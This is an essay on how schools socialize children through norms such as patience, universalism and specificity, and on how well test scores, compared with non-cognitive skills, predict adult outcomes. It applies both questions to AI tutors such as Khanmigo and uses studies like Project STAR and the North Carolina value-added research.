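Achievement means that a pupil's mark depends on what she did, not on who she is. At home she is her parents' daughter whether or not she can do fractions. This norm requires the same tasks and standards for everyone, and Labaree points out that it also relies on pupils being the same age. Siblings differ in age, so a contest between them is rarely fair. Classmates differ in family background but are about equally old, so comparing them looks reasonable.

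Universalism means that a Friday deadline applies to every pupil in the year. A child is special to her parents, but to the school she is one fifth-grader among many, and a new pupil has to follow the same rules. The teacher addresses the class as a group, and other children or another teacher could fill the same roles. According to Dreeben, children get their sense of fairness in public life from being treated this way.

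Specificity means that a teacher's interest in a pupil is limited. A maths teacher needs to know whether the pupil did her homework, and perhaps whether she was ill, but has no general right to know about her private life. Pupils change teachers every year, and older pupils have a different one for each subject, so they get used to short relationships with a single purpose.

None of these norms is good everywhere. A family that gave affection according to achievement would be cruel, so children also have to learn where each norm applies. Real schools also follow the norms less strictly than the theory describes. Labaree notes that teachers are more effective when pupils like them, and that friendships make workplaces nicer and more efficient.

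### Jackson on the daily grind

Parsons and Dreeben reasoned mostly from the structure of schools, while Philip Jackson, an American education researcher, drew on observations in elementary classrooms for *Life in Classrooms* (1968). *Philip Jackson — The Daily Grind* (Labaree, 2025) reprints the book's best-known chapter. Jackson estimated that a child spends a little over 1,000 hours a year in class and about 7,000 by the end of elementary school. An adult who went to church for an hour every Sunday would need 150 years to spend as much time there. Jackson thought that with so many hours in class, the routine could matter as much as the lessons.

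Philip Jackson described crowds, praise and power as three facts of classroom life, and together he called them the hidden curriculum. Other researchers took up the term for what pupils learn from the way school is organised rather than from its lessons.

A teacher in one study had as many as 1,000 exchanges with pupils in a day. Somebody has to decide who speaks, who gets the scissors and when to move from spelling to arithmetic. For the pupils, Jackson wrote, this means delay, refusal, interruption and having to ignore the people sitting next to them. They have to learn patience. By his definition, a patient child keeps volunteering after the teacher has passed over him or her several times, while an impatient child shouts out the answer and an apathetic one stops putting up a hand.

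Jackson uses "praise" as shorthand for constant evaluation. Teachers judge pupils aloud, classmates laugh or applaud, and pupils can often see for themselves that they have failed. Pupils have to cope with being judged and with watching other children be judged. Much of this judgement isn't about schoolwork. Jackson noticed that teachers rarely lose their temper over a wrong answer but do over lateness, noise or pushing in line. Even praise for a correct answer is partly praise for getting it in the right way, since a child who had read it off a neighbour's paper or called it out without waiting would have got a different reaction.

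Power is the most obvious of the three, since children must attend school and the teacher is in charge. Pupils respond by complying and also by pretending to comply, such as by feigning interest in a discussion or putting up a hand when the teacher asks who has finished the homework, even if they haven't. Jackson thought that succeeding in school partly involves learning to falsify one's behaviour. Labaree adds that the familiar warning "Don't let me see you do that again" tells a child to stop but also hints that misbehaviour out of sight is acceptable.

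Jackson was therefore describing the hidden curriculum more than recommending it. He also saw that it depends on class size, since a teacher who dealt with one pupil at a time, as in tutoring, would not need most of this traffic control.

### Bowles and Gintis on obedience

In *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976), the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis agreed that schools shape behaviour through their organisation, but they thought this mostly served employers. Pupils, like workers, have little say over what they do. They take orders from teachers as workers do from managers, and they work for marks as workers do for wages. Bowles and Gintis called this the correspondence principle.

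They also argued that the training depends on the jobs pupils are likely to get. Schools for working-class children stress following rules, while colleges that lead to the professions give students more freedom and expect them to work unsupervised. *Schools and Schooling* (1981), an anthropological chapter, argues similarly that children's different experiences in the classroom help maintain relations between groups outside it.

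Bowles and Gintis drew part of their evidence from grades. At one New York high school, pupils whom classmates rated as dependable, punctual and persevering got better grades than their test scores would predict, and pupils rated as creative or independent got worse ones. This suggests that teachers reward compliance, but the finding comes from a single school and does not show that school made pupils compliant.

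Dreeben disagrees with Bowles and Gintis about what the norms are for. In Dreeben's view, the rule that a pupil must wait to speak lets thirty people share a room fairly, and every adult needs something like it. Bowles and Gintis think it gets a future factory worker used to asking permission. This is partly a dispute about values, but part of it could be tested. Dreeben's account implies that all schools teach roughly the same norms, because they all have classes, tests and yearly changes of teacher. Bowles and Gintis predict that the norms differ with the pupils' likely jobs.

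If Bowles and Gintis are right, a pupil who spends less time in an ordinary class might be better off, because she would still learn maths but get less practice in sitting still to suit other people. An AI tutor would not necessarily give her more freedom, though. In the Tennessee trial, the software chose the exercises, recorded each attempt and showed the teacher everyone's progress on a dashboard. A follower of Bowles and Gintis could argue that this prepares pupils for warehouse jobs in which a computer sets and times their tasks.

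### What might change for a pupil alone with an AI tutor

The table lists five school arrangements and the norms that these writers linked to them. The last column is inference from how AI tutors work. None of the trials measured whether pupils learned more or less of any of these norms.

| Arrangement at school | Norm that pupils supposedly learn from it | What a pupil alone with an AI tutor meets instead (inference) |
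|---|---|---|
| Waiting one's turn | Patience: holding back without giving up | A reply within seconds, and no other child who wants the tutor's attention |
| Public evaluation | Achievement: standing depends on what one does | Private feedback. Nobody laughs or applauds, and the pupil doesn't see anyone else succeed or fail |
| Being treated as one of a category, such as fifth-graders | Universalism: the same rules for everyone in the category | Exercises that fit the pupil's own scores. The tutor may hold everyone to the same rules, but the pupil never sees it do so |
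| Working beside others without copying or chatting | Independence: doing one's own work | No neighbour to copy from or ignore, but help available at every step |
| A new teacher each year and, later, for each subject | Specificity: relationships limited to one purpose | One tutor that can cover any subject, for years, and will often chat about other things |

The clearest changes are in the first two rows, and both have obvious benefits. Less waiting saves time, especially for quick and keen pupils, who Jackson noted wait the most when a class has to finish an exercise together. Private feedback spares children embarrassment. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship*, a teaching essay that is generally sceptical of AI tutors, concedes that a student may be better off taking an awkward question to a machine than to a judgemental teacher. But with private feedback, children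 get less practice with public mistakes like that of the boy who got his fractions wrong at the board.

AI tutors could help or hinder children in learning universalism. Software has no favourites and doesn't get tired, so it may apply a rule more evenly than any teacher. But children probably learn that a rule applies to everyone by watching it applied to others, including those they envy or dislike. A pupil who sees only her own screen can't tell whether her classmates are treated the same way.

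Whether an AI tutor teaches independence depends heavily on its design. A tutor that withholds answers makes pupils do some of the work, but an open chatbot may not, as pupils in Türkiye found when they sat an exam without it. Even a well-designed tutor is always available, though, while a teacher of thirty children is not. Dreeben thought pupils learned independence partly because their teacher had limited time for each of them.

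A good objection to the table is that most of it applies equally to a human tutor. A child working with a private maths tutor doesn't queue or perform in front of classmates either, and hardly anyone worries about that child's socialization. So whatever the pupil loses comes mainly from working one to one, and AI matters because it could make one-to-one work cheap enough to fill much of the school day.

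Unlike software, a human tutor is a person whom the pupil can please or let down. An essay from Western University centres its case on this, arguing that students work harder when a teacher they respect expects something of them, and that nobody feels a feedback program will be proud or disappointed. This is an opinion with no trial behind it, and people do get attached to chatbots. But it fits Durkheim's view of authority. In *Education and Sociology* (1922), he defined education as the influence of adult generations on those who are not yet ready for social life. Adults influence children through an AI tutor by writing its instructions, but the child never meets them.

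Rose Luckin, who studies educational technology at University College London, uses a list of 19 "acts of learning" in *AI Tutors Support 16 Percent of Learning* (Social Science Space, 2026). She argues that AI tutors mainly serve rehearsal and explanation, plus parts of tutorial discussion and assessment, but not acts such as working together and taking part in a community. The 16% is probably three of the 19 acts, which would make it a share of items on a list, not a measure of how much children learn from each. Still, the list is a useful reminder that an excellent tutor can leave out most of what happens in a classroom.

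The pupils in the Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials were less isolated than the pupil in the table, because they had a teacher and classmates in the room. Two children who share an AI tutor, as in Sierra Leone, may also have to wait their turn.

### How strong is the evidence for the classic accounts?

The classic writers mostly looked at how schools work and inferred what children learn. They saw that pupils wait in line and concluded that pupils learn patience. But a child might wait in line for six years and learn only to dislike waiting. Everett Wilson, who edited *Moral Education*, the English version of Durkheim's lectures, admitted in his introduction that "the argument is often better than the evidence".

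Jackson observed classrooms, mainly in well-off schools whose teachers thought of themselves as progressive. He wrote that nobody knew how much time pupils spent waiting or could predict how a particular child would react to it. He thought the ways pupils cope would probably carry over to other parts of life, but he did not follow them outside the classroom to check.

To find out how school affects children's behaviour, researchers would ideally compare children who go to school with similar children who don't, but in rich countries nearly all children go. A partial substitute is to compare the same children during the school year and over the summer holiday. Downey, Workman and von Hippel (2019) did this with 14,029 American pupils in 836 schools in *Socioeconomic, Ethnic, Racial, and Gender Gaps in Children’s Social/Behavioral Skills*.

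Teachers rated the children near the start and end of kindergarten, first grade and second grade, when they were about five to eight years old. (In the autumns of first and second grade, only a random part of the sample took part.) The ratings covered five areas:

- approaches to learning, such as paying attention, finishing tasks and following classroom rules
- self-control, such as keeping one's temper and accepting classmates' ideas
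- interpersonal skills, such as making friends and comforting other children
- disruptive behaviour, such as arguing and fighting
- signs of worry or loneliness

Several of these items resemble what the sociologists described. "Worked independently" is roughly Dreeben's independence, and following rules is the core of Durkheim's discipline. None of the items matches universalism or specificity.

Downey and colleagues asked whether school widens or narrows the gaps between groups of children. Both home and school affect children during term, but only home does in summer. If school were widening a gap, the gap should grow faster during term than in summer.

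When they started kindergarten, children from the best-off fifth of families were already 0.49 SD ahead of those from the worst-off fifth in approaches to learning, and girls were 0.42 SD ahead of boys. By the end of second grade, these gaps had grown to 0.62 and 0.51 SD, so about four fifths of each had been there from the start. In data from the American Institute for Boys and Men on roughly 1.9 million children between 2013 and 2024, girls were also 0.31 SD ahead in social-emotional skills at the start of kindergarten.

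Where gaps did grow, they grew no faster in term than in summer. Downey and colleagues compared the two seasons 60 times, across different skills, groups and methods of analysis. Six comparisons were statistically significant at the usual threshold, when chance alone would produce about three, and no gap grew consistently faster in one season across all the methods. At these ages, school seems neither to create inequality in social and behavioural skills nor to reduce it much. This counts against the strongest form of the Bowles and Gintis argument, that school itself produces different characters in children of different social classes, although their argument was more about older pupils.

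School could have a large effect on behaviour that the study would miss, because the study looks at gaps between groups. Suppose that girls wait their turn 60% of the time and boys 50% at the start of a school year, and that the figures are 80% and 70% by the end. Both groups have improved by 20 points, but the gap is still ten points. A study of gaps would find no change, even if Durkheim were entirely right.

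Teacher ratings also make average change hard to see. After the summer, a child gets a new teacher, who may be stricter than the last one. Downey and colleagues allowed for this in some analyses by comparing children with the same teacher. But teachers also seem to judge pupils against others at the same school, since only about 8% of the variation in ratings lies between schools. If every child in a school became more patient, the teachers might well raise their expectations and give the same ratings as before. Measuring norms directly is also difficult, but ratings like these are among the least suitable tools for detecting a change that affects everyone.

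Other research suggests that school does affect these skills. Burrage and colleagues (2008) and McCrea and colleagues (1999) found that children with more years of formal schooling had better executive functions, the mental abilities people use to hold back an impulse or keep a task in mind. Downey and colleagues cite a study of kindergarten classes by Jennings and DiPrete (2010), in which having an above-average teacher instead of a below-average one raised children's social and behavioural skills by 0.185 SD, compared with 0.141 SD for reading and 0.042 SD for maths.

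That 0.185 SD is about three times the yearly maths gain in the Khanmigo trial. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one comes from teachers' ratings of five-year-olds and the other from a standardized test of adolescents. But they make it plausible that changing who teaches a child, and how, could affect behaviour at least as much as AI tutors have so far affected maths scores. Whether such effects last or matter in adult life is a separate question.

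The amount of time also matters. In the second year of the Khanmigo trial, pupils logged about 10.8 hours of practice, about 1% of the roughly 1,000 hours that Jackson counted in a school year. It would be surprising if that had made them much less patient or fair while the other 99% of school went on as before. A school that gave two hours of a six-hour day to solitary work with an AI tutor would replace a third of the school day, and none of these trials tested anything close to that.

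## How much do skills outside the tests matter in adult life?

Economists have compared how much schools' effects on test scores and on behaviour matter once pupils grow up. The effects on behaviour seem to matter much more for finishing high school, but there is good evidence that raising test scores also increases earnings. The popular claim that gains in non-cognitive skills last longer than gains on tests is not well supported. None of this research concerns AI tutors, so it can only suggest what a trial that records test scores alone might miss.

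### Equal scores, unequal lives

Americans who leave high school without a diploma can earn a certificate, the GED, by passing a set of tests that takes about seven hours, and many people treat it as equivalent to finishing school. *The Myth of Achievement Tests*, by Heckman, Humphries and Kautz, reports that GED holders score as well on achievement tests as high-school graduates who do not enrol in college. But graduates do far better in earnings, employment, further education and health.

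GED holders score higher on tests than other dropouts. But after researchers adjust for that difference, the two groups earn about the same, so the certificate seems to add little to earnings.

Heckman and colleagues attribute the gap between high school graduates and GED holders to character skills, which overlap heavily with non-cognitive skills. This is plausible because finishing school takes years of turning up, handing in work and getting along with teachers, while the GED takes about a day.

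But nobody assigned people at random to graduate or drop out, and the two groups differ in more than character. Many young women leave school because they are pregnant or getting married, and caring for a small child would hold back their careers however persistent they were. Employers may also value the certificate less than a diploma. The GED research is good evidence that equal scores don't mean equal prospects, but weaker evidence about why. It also doesn't show whether school creates the missing skills or merely reveals who already has them.

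### A good kindergarten class and earnings at 27

An experiment in Tennessee in the late 1980s addresses that question more directly. Project STAR randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to classes within their schools, from kindergarten to third grade. The state wanted to know whether small classes helped, but some children also got, by chance, a better teacher or better classmates than others in the same school.

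A team led by the economist Raj Chetty published a follow-up in 2011, using administrative records of the pupils' adult lives. The team measured the quality of each child's class by the other children's average score at the end of the year. A high average suggests that something in the class went well, though it doesn't show what.

Children from better classes scored higher on tests at the end of the year, but that advantage faded in later grades. Researchers call this shrinking of a programme's effect after it ends "fade-out". Yet at 27 the same people earned more and were more likely to have gone to college. They had also kept an advantage on non-cognitive measures, based on later teachers' ratings of traits such as effort and disruptive behaviour.

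Because of the random assignment, this is strong evidence that a good early classroom can have lasting benefits that tests a few years later don't pick up. It is much weaker evidence that non-cognitive skills were the reason those benefits lasted into adulthood, since nobody randomly assigned the skills. The result also partly supports the use of tests, because the team identified good classes by their test scores, so the immediate test did contain information about later earnings.

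*Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example from Boston's public preschools. Children who got a year of preschool by lottery went further in education as adults than children who did not. In elementary school, however, the two groups had not differed in test scores or in how many needed special education. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the preschool year had no effect.

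### Measuring a teacher's effect on behaviour

In both of these studies, researchers had to infer the role of behaviour after the fact. C. Kirabo Jackson, an economist at Northwestern University, measured teachers' effects on behaviour directly in a 2018 study, which he explains in Education Next's *The Full Measure of a Teacher*.

Kirabo Jackson used records of all ninth-graders in North Carolina's public schools from 2005 to 2012, about 574,000 pupils in 872 high schools. He focused on the 93% who took first-year English and one of three standard maths courses, because the state had test scores for those subjects.

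1. He built a behaviour index for each pupil from absences, suspensions, grade point average and whether the pupil moved up to tenth grade on time. He also averaged each pupil's maths and English scores into a test index.
2. He checked how well each index predicted later success, such as graduating on time. He compared pupils with similar eighth-grade scores and behaviour, and adjusted for parental education, gender and race.
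3. He estimated each teacher's value-added on both indexes. Value-added is a teacher's or school's estimated contribution to a pupil outcome, after allowing for the pupils' earlier results and background. For example, suppose pupils with a certain record usually miss eight days of school in ninth grade, but those with one particular teacher miss only six. The method credits that teacher with a two-day improvement.
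4. He tested whether pupils of high value-added teachers were more likely to graduate. To rate a teacher, he used only that teacher's results from other years. Otherwise, an unusually conscientious class would raise both the teacher's rating and the graduation rate, and the teacher would seem to have caused the second.

The table gives the main results. A teacher or pupil "one SD higher" is at about the 85th percentile instead of the middle.

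| | Test scores | Behaviour index |
|---|---|---|
| Change in on-time graduation for a pupil one SD higher on the index | 1.9 percentage points | 15.8 percentage points |
| Change in on-time graduation for pupils whose teacher is one SD higher in value-added | 0.12 percentage points | 1.46 percentage points |
| Share of the top 10% of teachers for graduation who are also in the top 10% on this measure | 20% | 93% |
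| Share of the bottom 10% of teachers for graduation who are also in the bottom 10% on this measure | 32% | 89% |

Kirabo Jackson found that a teacher who is good at raising test scores produces about one extra graduate per 1,000 pupils, compared with about 15 for a teacher who is good at improving behaviour. He found the same pattern for plans to attend college and for taking the SAT, a college entrance exam.

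Teachers who are good at raising test scores are often not good at improving behaviour. Among the third of teachers who were worst at improving behaviour, nearly 40% were above average at raising test scores, compared with only 58% of the best third. Test scores are therefore a weak guide to which teachers reduce absences or suspensions.

The tenfold difference probably exaggerates the importance of non-cognitive skills. A pupil who has to repeat ninth grade is unlikely to graduate on time, so one part of the behaviour index is almost an early measure of graduation itself. Grades also depend on how much a pupil has learned, which makes the index partly cognitive. And a teacher who marks generously can improve grades and progression without changing pupils' behaviour. Kirabo Jackson acknowledges this last problem and warns against rewarding teachers for the index unless somebody solves it.

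I would also put little weight on the 93%.

Education Next describes the bottom group as the teachers with the lowest "predicted impacts" on graduation. The wording suggests that these predictions come from the two value-added measures. If they do, a large overlap with the stronger measure is almost inevitable.

*The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact* (Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov, 2022) looks beyond graduation by linking North Carolina's school records to arrest records. Having a teacher who was one SD better at keeping pupils out of trouble lowered a pupil's chance of later arrest by 2.7 percentage points, or 11% of the average rate. Teachers' effects on arrests were unrelated to their effects on test scores. A teacher can't lower arrests by marking generously, so this measure avoids the grading problem.

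### High schools in Chicago

Pupils change teachers every year but usually spend several years in the same high school. Jackson, Porter and colleagues (2020) estimated the value-added of Chicago's public high schools in *School Effects on Socioemotional Development, School-Based Arrests, and Educational Attainment*. They used surveys in which pupils described their own social well-being and how hard they worked, rather than an index built from school records.

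Among high schools with the same effect on test scores, those that did more to improve ninth graders' survey answers had fewer arrests at school, and more of their pupils finished high school and went to college.

Jackson and colleagues also found that, for most later outcomes, schools' value-added on surveys and test scores together explained more than twice as much of the variance in school effects as value-added on test scores alone. Doubling the variance widens the spread, measured by the standard deviation, by about 40%. If test scores alone predicted a typical gap of 5 percentage points in graduation rates between good and bad schools, both measures together would predict a gap of at least 7.

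A follow-up, *Who Benefits From Attending Effective High Schools?* (Jackson, Kiguel and colleagues, 2024), found that effective schools did most to raise graduation and college attendance and reduce arrests among the least advantaged pupils. Test scores understated the long-run importance of a good school especially for these pupils, partly because the pupils seemed to respond more to what good schools do besides raising scores. Schools often give AI tutors to pupils who are behind. If the Chicago pattern is general, tests give the least complete picture of those pupils.

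The Chicago survey answers avoid North Carolina's problem of lenient marking, but pupils at different schools may judge themselves by different standards. Still, the answers predicted arrests and college attendance, which suggests that they contained real information.

### The case for test scores

There is also direct evidence that test gains matter in adult life. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked school district records to tax records for more than a million children. They estimated teachers' value-added on test scores alone, then tracked how the pupils fared as adults.

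Pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Chetty and colleagues estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, which discounts money that arrives years later. In a class of 25, that is $10,000 per pupil from one year with the average teacher.

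This contradicts the North Carolina study less directly than it seems to. Chetty and colleagues followed younger pupils to adult earnings, while Kirabo Jackson followed ninth-graders only to the end of high school. Graduating may depend mostly on turning up and passing courses, while later earnings may depend more on maths skills. Neither study rules out the other's conclusion, and Kirabo Jackson recommends using both measures.

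Rising scores across whole states are also associated with better adult outcomes. In a 2022 working paper, Elena Doty, Thomas Kane, Tyler Patterson and Douglas Staiger compared birth cohorts from different US states. Cohorts whose eighth-grade maths scores were one standard deviation higher later had about 8% more income, more education and fewer arrests. States differ in many ways that could affect both scores and incomes, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomized trial. But the comparison uses average scores for whole populations, so it doesn't depend on identifying good teachers.

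By a rough calculation, even a small test gain could be worth much more than the $15 that a Khanmigo licence costs. The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee found a gain of 0.06 SD over a school year. If income rises by 8% per SD, that gain would raise it by about 0.5%, or $5,000 for somebody who earns $1 million over a lifetime. If only 18% of the gain survived, which is about what Hart and colleagues' research on fade-out suggests after a year or two, it would still be worth about $900.

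The real figure could easily be lower. The gain may keep fading, earnings decades away are worth less today, and knowing more maths may not account for all of the 8%. But the figure could be far below $900 and still exceed $15, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a small gain on a maths test because tests don't measure everything.

### Do non-cognitive gains last longer?

Project STAR encouraged the idea that programmes have lasting effects because gains in non-cognitive skills persist after test gains disappear. If that were generally true, trials that measured only test scores would miss the longest-lasting benefits.

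*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, a meta-analysis by Hart, Bailey and colleagues, tested the idea by pooling the results of 86 randomized trials of educational programmes, with 56,662 participants. The trials had measured the same skills at the end of the programme and again later.

Six to twelve months later, the effects on social-emotional and cognitive skills had faded at about the same rate. After one to two years, cognitive effects had, if anything, lasted slightly better. Across both kinds of skill, about 45% of a difference in initial effects remained at the first follow-up and about 18% at the second. If one programme's initial effect was 0.10 SD larger than another's, it would be ahead by about 0.045 SD after six to twelve months and 0.018 SD after one to two years.

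Some researchers prefer to call fade-out "catch-up", because children in the programme don't forget what they learned and the others learn it later. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) argue that the term is misleadingly positive, because the comparison group in a randomized trial shows what the pupils in the programme would have achieved without it. If the groups end up level, the programme's pupils would have reached that level anyway.

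The general claim that non-cognitive gains last longer than cognitive ones looks wrong, at least for the first two years. The Project STAR result could still hold, because it involved ratings made several years after kindergarten. Non-cognitive skills can also matter a great deal even if programmes have trouble changing them permanently. But if an AI tutor makes pupils more persistent, the effect will probably shrink about as quickly as a gain in maths.

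Test results at the end of a programme are at least some guide to its effect a year later. Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, studied trials of a maths curriculum for young children at many sites. A larger effect at the end of the programme strongly predicted a larger effect one year later. The effect faded faster at sites where pupils learned more in the following year, although many people expect good later teaching to preserve early gains.

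### From early gains to adult outcomes

Predicting adult outcomes is much harder. For their 2025 paper, Hart and colleagues searched for every randomized trial of a US educational programme that measured both children's skills at the end of the programme and their outcomes as adults. They found 29 programmes, including Project STAR, preschools, charter schools and courses to prevent drug use among young teenagers. The adult outcomes, measured on average about 14 years later, included education, employment, crime, health and substance use.

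Averaged within each programme, the initial effect was 0.14 SD. It fell to 0.07 SD after six to twelve months, 0.06 SD after one to two years and 0.04 SD in adulthood. Effects usually shrank to a low level and stayed there, rather than vanishing and reappearing as Project STAR and the Boston preschools suggest. That level isn't trivial, since an effect of 0.05 SD in these trials was equivalent to a rise of about 3 percentage points in college enrolment.

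Then Hart and colleagues asked whether programmes with larger initial effects also had larger adult effects. Their best-fitting line was:

adult effect = 0.03 + 0.13 × initial effect

By this formula, a programme with no initial effect would have an adult effect of 0.03 SD, and one with an initial effect of 0.10 SD would have an adult effect of 0.043 SD. Measured skills at the end of a programme therefore explained only about a quarter of the average adult effect. The estimated slope of 0.13 is very imprecise and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It falls to 0.04 if one programme, Perry Preschool, is left out, and rises to 0.21 if another, Higher Achievement, is left out.

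When the two kinds of skill were separated, initial effects on cognitive skills predicted adult outcomes with a slope of 0.16, and initial effects on social-emotional skills with a slope of −0.06. The difference could easily be due to chance, and social-emotional effects better predicted later substance use. Still, this is the most direct comparison available from randomized trials, and it does not support the view that early social-emotional gains predict adult outcomes better than early cognitive gains.

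Measurement may partly explain why these results differ from those of the teacher and school studies, in which behaviour added so much. Kirabo Jackson used attendance, suspensions and grades over a whole year, while many of the trials used ratings and questionnaires that may be noisier. The value-added studies also drew on hundreds of thousands of pupils, while the meta-analysis had 29 data points. Both kinds of evidence are consistent with non-cognitive skills mattering, but only the value-added studies suggest that they matter more than test scores, and mainly for finishing school and staying out of trouble.

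Hart and colleagues favour another explanation for lasting effects. In their theory, a programme affects many skills and circumstances slightly, and these reinforce one another. A boy who reads a little better may enjoy school more, miss fewer days and get into a better class, even after his reading advantage has shrunk. If so, it may be a mistake to look for the one crucial skill that a test leaves out. Their results fit the theory, but they did not design the study to test it.

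Effects measured one to two years after a programme predicted adult effects much better than those measured at its end. The slope for the later measurements was 0.94, close to one for one, but it came from only 13 programmes and fell to 0.71 in a stricter comparison of eight. A delayed measurement may therefore be more informative than additional measurements taken at the end of a programme.

### Would any of this apply to AI tutors?

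The research covers human teachers, whole schools and programmes that people ran. Applying it to AI tutors requires some assumptions that nobody has tested.

An AI tutor is unlikely to affect pupils' behaviour enough to matter when they use it for only about 11 hours a year, as in the second year of the Khanmigo trial. A ninth-grade teacher typically sees a class for more than 100 hours a year and can notice when a pupil is missing.

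Another assumption is that the records mean the same thing once pupils have AI. Grade point average is part of Kirabo Jackson's behaviour index because pupils usually need to do their homework to get good grades. A pupil who lets a chatbot write her essays may hand in everything on time and get better marks while becoming less persistent. Her index would then rise, though her chances in adult life might not improve. Absences and suspensions are harder for software to distort.

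The case for test scores also assumes that a gain from an AI tutor is worth as much as the same gain from a teacher. Teachers who raise scores may also do other things that help their pupils earn more, such as expecting a lot of them, and an AI tutor may not provide these. In that case, a gain of 0.06 SD from software would be worth less than 0.06 SD from a teacher. The trials in the 2025 meta-analysis can't settle this, because only one of the 29 programmes resembled a maths tutor in a chat window in targeting cognitive skills alone, while 93% targeted social-emotional skills.

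Finally, employers would have to keep rewarding the same skills. The average programme in the meta-analysis began in 1991, and its pupils went on to work in an economy without language models. Knowing maths might be worth less when software can do much of it, or more if people need it to check the software's work. The value of turning up on time and getting along with colleagues could change too. A twelve-year-old who used Khanmigo in 2025 will be 27 in 2040, the age at which the Project STAR team measured earnings.

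## When does a test-only trial give the wrong verdict?

A school choosing an AI tutor now can't wait until 2040 to see what its pupils earn. An opinion essay in Education Week (2019) makes the same point about education policy in general: whatever people think of test scores as predictors, decisions can't wait years for adult outcomes. Trials therefore need a proxy, usually a test score. A test score can easily overstate or understate the later benefit. But it leads a school to buy a tool that leaves its pupils worse off only if the tool does harm that the test misses, and that harm outweighs the benefit the test measures.

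### Two skills and one later outcome

Suppose that a later outcome, such as income at 27, depends on a tested skill T, such as maths, and a non-cognitive skill N, such as persistence. The effect of a programme on that outcome is then

effect = a × (change in T) + b × (change in N)

All changes are in standard deviations (SD). The weight a is how much the later outcome rises when T rises by 1 SD and N stays the same, and b is how much it rises when N rises by 1 SD and T stays the same. A trial that records only test scores measures the change in T, and basing a verdict on that change alone means treating the change in N as zero.

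In this example, a = 0.10, b = 0.15 and an AI tutor raises T by 0.10 SD. These numbers are illustrative, since no trial of an AI tutor has estimated a or b. The test-only verdict is a gain of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 SD in the later outcome. The table compares this with the true effect for four possible changes in N.

| Change in N | Effect through N | True total effect | Test-only verdict of 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
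| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | Right |
| +0.05 SD | +0.0075 | 0.0175 | Too low |
| −0.04 SD | −0.006 | 0.004 | Too high |
| −0.10 SD | −0.015 | −0.005 | Wrong sign |

The total turns negative if N falls by more than 0.010 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.067 SD. A fall that size would move the middle pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th, which a teacher would hardly notice.

A school that looks only at test scores can also make the opposite mistake and turn down a tutor that helps. If a tutor left test scores unchanged but raised N by 0.05 SD, it would improve the later outcome by 0.0075 SD.

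The break-even fall in N equals the test gain multiplied by a/b, so it depends on how much each skill matters for the outcome. With the North Carolina estimates for on-time graduation, the break-even fall would drop from 0.067 to about 0.012 SD. With the slopes from the meta-analysis of 29 programmes, no fall in N would reverse the verdict, because the slope for social-emotional skills was slightly negative. In New York City, according to an abstract posted by Education Research Report (2025), school climate and engagement surveys predicted schools' effects on graduation better than test scores did, but test scores were better for college attainment. How well a test-only trial guides a decision could therefore depend on the goal.

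A tool that pupils use for only 11 hours a year could still do enough harm to matter, because the test gain from 11 hours is also small and a small fall in N would cancel it. In the Khanmigo trial, the gain was 0.06 SD, and with the illustrative weights a fall of 0.04 SD in N would offset it. The test-only verdict on that trial probably still has the right sign, because the pupils stayed in small groups with a teacher and little else in their day changed.

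### Why test scores often predict more than they measure

Pupils who do well on tests also tend to be more persistent. Suppose a pupil who is 1 SD higher on T is typically 0.3 SD higher on N (another illustrative number). A researcher who used old school records to relate later outcomes to test scores alone would then find a weight of 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.145, because the weight would include part of the contribution of persistence.

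With that weight, a test gain of 0.10 SD predicts a later gain of 0.0145 SD. The prediction is correct for a programme that also raises N by 0.03 SD, the usual proportion. For software that raises T but not N, the true later gain is 0.010 SD, so the prediction is 45% too high.

If good teaching usually improves maths and persistence together, a maths test is a reasonable summary of both, even though it has no questions about persistence. This is probably the best defence of test-only trials. It is probably also their main weakness, because nobody knows whether AI tutors improve the two skills in the same proportion as teachers do.

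### Predicting from several early measures

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use the size of a tumour to judge a cancer drug before they know how long patients live. They call such a measure a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome. The method needs a trial with early measures and an older dataset with both those measures and the later outcome.

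*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) explains the steps using the example of a cash payment to parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know how the payment affects high-school graduation, but they have only observed the children at age 10.

1. In the older dataset, they work out how well school enrolment, test scores and height at 10 predict graduation at 18.
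2. They use that formula to predict each child's chance of graduating in the trial. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. They compare the average index of the children whose parents got the money with that of the other children.

In the simplest version, you multiply the programme's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight and add up the results. The economist Jesse Rothstein writes out this sum for cognitive and non-cognitive skills in the slides *Forecasting Long-Term Effects of Investments in Children and Youth*, and it is the same as the two-skill formula.

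The index gives the true long-term effect under three conditions:

- Chance, or something as good as chance, decided who got the programme.
- The programme affects the later outcome only through the early measures. If two pupils have the same background and the same early measures, knowing which one had the AI tutor doesn't help to predict how they will do.
- The early measures predict the later outcome equally well in the older dataset and in the trial.

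Randomization satisfies only the first condition. Athey and colleagues illustrate the second with an education programme that affects wages through maths, language and social skills. An index based on just one of these skills would be biased because it would leave out the programme's effects through the other two.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside county, access to the programme was randomised among 5,445 people, and researchers followed their employment for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside most of the Riverside follow-up and built an index from the first six quarters, using records of 13,725 people in three other places.

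| Estimate of the effect on employment in Riverside | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average over the first six quarters | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index from the first six quarters | 6.1 |
| True average over nine years | 6.4 |

The benefit shrank over time, so the early effect was almost twice the nine-year effect. The index corrected for nearly all of this difference. An index based on only the first quarter would have predicted 1.1 points, so even a good method needs enough early data.

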